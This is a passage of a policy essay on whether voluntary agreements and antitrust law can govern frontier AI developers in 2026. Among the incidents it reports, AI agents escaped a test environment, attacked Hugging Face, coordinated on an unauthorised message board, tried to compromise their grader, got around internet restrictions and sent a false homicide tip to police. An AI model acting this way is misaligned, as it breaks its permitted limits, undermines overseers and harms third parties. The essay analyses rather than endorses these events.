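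These companies also own parts of one another. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27%, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Google therefore profits when a direct competitor does well. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated as if every company were independent.

The leading companies' advantage in capability is less clear. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score, gave Anthropic's two best models 58 and 56 at the end of September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 earlier that month. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from Chinese developers and scored between 44 and 46. A combined score can hide a bigger gap in a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking, but the Chinese developers are close enough to take customers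 from an American company that delays a release. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't withdraw them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Why a few firms can agree, and can also bend the rules

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups find it easier than large ones to provide something that benefits all their members. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of trust that would cost the industry $10 billion. With five equal firms, each gains $2 billion, so any of them would pay for the precaution alone. With 500, each gains only $20 million, so none of them would.

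George Stigler used similar reasoning in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) to reach a gloomier conclusion. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise to get the regulation they want, while most members of the public lose too little to bother resisting. For example, five AI companies might support a safety test that costs $50 million per model. They could easily afford it, and it would keep out a start-up that couldn't. The test might be good, and the companies might sincerely believe in it, but a legislator couldn't infer much about its quality from their support.

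### When keeping a promise pays

Game theory can help explain when a voluntary norm will survive. In a simple game, all the leading companies agree to test each new model for three months before releasing it. Each company earns c per period while they all do this. A company that secretly skips the tests earns more, d per period, because it reaches customers first. After L periods the others notice and stop testing too, and from then on every company earns p per period, which is less than c.

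Companies also value later profits less than immediate ones. A company with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 treats a dollar in the next period as worth 80 cents now. Keeping the norm forever is then worth c/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings in d for L periods and p afterwards, which is worth [d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1 − δ). So keeping the norm pays if

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

The top of the fraction is what a company gains per period by cheating, and the bottom is what it loses per period once the norm collapses. The table uses invented payoffs, with p always 6.

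| Situation | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|
| c = 10, d = 14, others notice after one period | 0.50 |
| The same, but others notice after three periods | 0.79 |
| An outside rival cuts c to 7, others notice after one period | 0.875 |
| The same rival, but others notice after three periods | 0.96 |
| The same rival, one period, and a penalty cuts d to 11 | 0.80 |

The discount factor depends on interest rates and on how likely the norm is to stop mattering. If a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance each period that somebody will gain an unbeatable lead and make the norm irrelevant, its factor can't be higher than 0.75. It would keep the norm if cheating came to light after one period but not if it took three. A more patient company, with a factor of 0.85, would keep the norm in both cases but would give it up once an outside rival started taking its customers.

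Evaluators who work inside the companies could notice a breach sooner, which reduces L, and a fine reduces d. Neither restores the business that companies lose to a developer outside the agreement. Recovering that business would take wider membership or a rule that also binds the outsider.

The model assumes the companies can tell when one of them breaks the agreement, which is easy if they agreed to a three-month delay but hard if they promised to keep risk acceptable. It also assumes they punish one firm's recklessness by all becoming reckless, a problem that a regulator avoids by fining only the offender. Finally, the model leaves out the possibility that an AI system released without its tests causes a disaster in the first period, which later punishment can't undo.

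### Promises made before the incidents

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum helped set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million, equal to about 80 minutes of Anthropic's reported revenue in July 2026. It has also published technical reports on testing models, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This work is useful but requires little of the members. Unlike the nuclear industry's institute, the Forum doesn't inspect its members, and it has no authority to delay a release.

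Cooperation has been easier where it protects the companies' sales and doesn't require them to give anything up. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

The promises made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, including most of the American leaders and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. That was a reasonable result for a voluntary agreement, but each company chose its own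 thresholds and could change them.

Two of the leading companies soon made their safety commitments depend partly on their competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but removed this promise from the framework that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

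In the model, this is a fall in c. Anthropic's position is defensible, because the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it. But people who had relied on the pledge learned that it depended on what competitors did. California's SB 53 didn't prevent the change, because it lets large developers amend their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

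The federal government then intervened without a new statute. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to let agencies examine advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release, and Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in the same month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. By July the companies knew that officials could take a model off the market without new legislation.

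### The July incidents and the pauses

That month OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking exercises. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

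The attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. These were accidents rather than secret breaches of an agreement, but if companies can take weeks or months to notice or disclose what their own models have done, competitors will probably take even longer to notice a skipped test, so L could easily be more than one for agreements of this kind.

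OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, six days before it started releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped more work after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI also disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, and delayed its newest model over safety concerns.

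These pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will make a real sacrifice for safety when no statute requires it. But each company decided by itself what to stop and when to restart, and competitors carried on. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. OpenAI's decision looks more like a manufacturer stopping production to fix a fault than compliance with a shared norm. The pauses also didn't end the problem. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

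### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, such as requiring a model that can break into software by itself to pass certain tests before further development. Eventually, governments worldwide, including undemocratic ones, would coordinate.

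Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it. Evaluators who can see training as it happens could notice a breach long before an outsider would. They could also tell competitors that a company was complying, without revealing how its models work.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas evaluators invited by a company need its continued cooperation and may hope for more work from it. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, so the companies had some experience of giving outsiders access. It isn't clear from public reports whether permanent evaluators had started work at either company by early December.

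### What the White House Accord had produced by December

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike Amodei's proposal, it includes no call to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they hack into systems, and a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

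The Accord is voluntary, and the companies can choose different auditors and testing methods. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could narrow the differences over time. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* does not require the auditors' findings to be published, but it does state that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

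Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists what they agreed. By 31 December the companies would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they would put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards and "aim to" hold a first board committee review. Nine weeks after the signing, the main public result was a timetable. Some companies may already have had similar teams, but no auditor had yet tested the Accord with an unwelcome finding.

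The Accord could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them in January 2028, and it covers six important companies. But an Illinois company that refuses an audit can face a penalty, while a signatory that misses a deadline under the Accord faces mainly embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

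### Which agreements antitrust law allows

Amodei's second step may be illegal if the companies take it by themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn some agreements, including those that serve only to restrict output, without considering their benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a pact to slow the development of AI could count as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

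In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court ruled that a group of competitors can't decide that competition is bad for the public, even if its aim is public safety.

Much useful cooperation on safety carries fairly little antitrust risk. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, companies can share technical details of vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defences much as they share information about cyberattacks, which officials said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If OpenAI found that a hidden instruction could make an agent empty a bank account, it could warn Google. Joint testing is usually defensible too. The antitrust risk grows when companies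 discuss release dates, spending on training or the pace of development, though each company can still slow down on its own.

Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law treats a joint slowdown that prevents a catastrophe. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down when they could have announced shared safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already protects such agreements because preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition.

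Antitrust law can also protect safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for cooperating on technology to reduce emissions and then agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI companies could break the law in the same way by agreeing on a set of tests and promising one another not to run stricter ones. An agreed minimum is therefore much safer, legally and in practice, if every company remains free to exceed it.

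Companies have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one when AI subscribers sued. The subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but allege an unlawful agreement to slow it down, basing the allegation partly on other executives' public endorsements of the essay. They would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since executives can endorse the same proposal without agreeing to act together.

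### The proposed exemptions

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a place for an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the Senate hadn't begun debating that bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

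The narrow exemption would mostly give companies more certainty about things they can probably do already. OpenAI says it needs no exemption for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An agreement to slow down is more likely to need one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover such an agreement.

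The AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption had a cool reception. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leaders from newcomers. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Some smaller technology companies had similar worries, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work doesn't need an exemption.

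Stigler's argument that established firms can use regulation to keep out newcomers also applies to safety agreements. If five companies could lawfully agree to train no model above a certain size, they could choose a size that suited them and left a sixth company unable to catch up. A broad antitrust exemption would be easier to defend if a public body set the limit and could end it. But then Congress might as well let that body impose the limit on every company, including those that refused to join the agreement.

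American law makes it safer for the companies to seek a legal limit together than to agree on one privately. The 1961 railway case established that they can normally lobby the government together for such a limit, and obeying it afterwards isn't a conspiracy. So a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down has a legal reason, as well as a strategic one, to ask for a statute. In their July letter, the employees also asked for government help instead of a private pact.

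### What the FTC inquiry covers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns consumer protection, not whether the companies agreed to slow down. Keith contrasts it with the FTC's 2024 study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, which was about competition. A person with knowledge of the inquiry told reporters that the agency would look for unfair or deceptive practices and probably examine harm from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The same person said the inquiry had begun before OpenAI's disclosure in July.

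On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) was the first report of them. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, among other subjects, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget reports that they also cover marketing materials and that the FTC plans to question top executives. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

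*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also includes METR. An evaluator's records could help the FTC check what a company knew. But companies may become more careful about what they show evaluators if they expect a regulator to read it later. The nuclear industry kept its inspection reports secret partly for this reason.

The inquiry could also give voluntary promises some legal force. The FTC has often taken action against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, because customers may have relied on those promises. If a company told customers that an independent auditor checked its models but had never hired one, the FTC could treat that as deception. Such a case would be harder to bring over the Accord's vaguer promises, particularly those a company only aims to keep. Ferguson, who would decide whether to bring a case,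 also sits on the White House's AI task force, and the administration helped negotiate the promises.

### Two readings of 2026

People who prefer voluntary action can argue that the leading companies restrained themselves faster than any legislature acted. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when no American statute could have required it to. Anthropic offered to admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and six companies promised outside audits a year before Illinois will require them. In April, before the incidents became public, Anthropic had already limited its Mythos Preview model to members of a security consortium because of the model's hacking abilities. AI Central mentions a less flattering explanation, that AI firms have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access.

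The other reading is that the companies acted after damage had been done and under threat of government action. In February, before the incidents, Anthropic was loosening its commitments because of competition. By the time of the pauses, officials had already forced two of its models off the market, Illinois had passed its law and the EU had gained the power to impose fines. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several federal proposals that followed in the summer and early autumn, from a compulsory "kill switch" to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

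Congress was less likely to pass a law than the number of bills suggests. In mid-September the House was about to leave for the election, its Speaker said AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Fear of a statute also probably wasn't the main reason for OpenAI's first pause. The company had just discovered that it couldn't reliably contain its own agents, which was a good reason to stop even without the threat of a law. It could also expect lawsuits and lost customers if containment failed again.

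The Accord's timing suggests that political pressure explains it better than voluntary cooperation alone. The companies signed it at the White House, with the FTC's chairman present, while several governments were considering or enforcing stricter rules. It gave the administration an alternative to a statute, and was less burdensome for the companies than an enforceable duty to meet a safety threshold. The companies may still have intended to keep their commitments.

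Both readings are consistent with the repeated game. The incidents made p look worse, because a race without safeguards could now lead to public break-ins and emergency shutdowns, and the threat of fines and lawsuits reduced d. As the incidents fade from memory, companies may again see a race as less damaging. The threat of punishment could fade too, unless legislators turn it into a law that a regulator has the staff to enforce.
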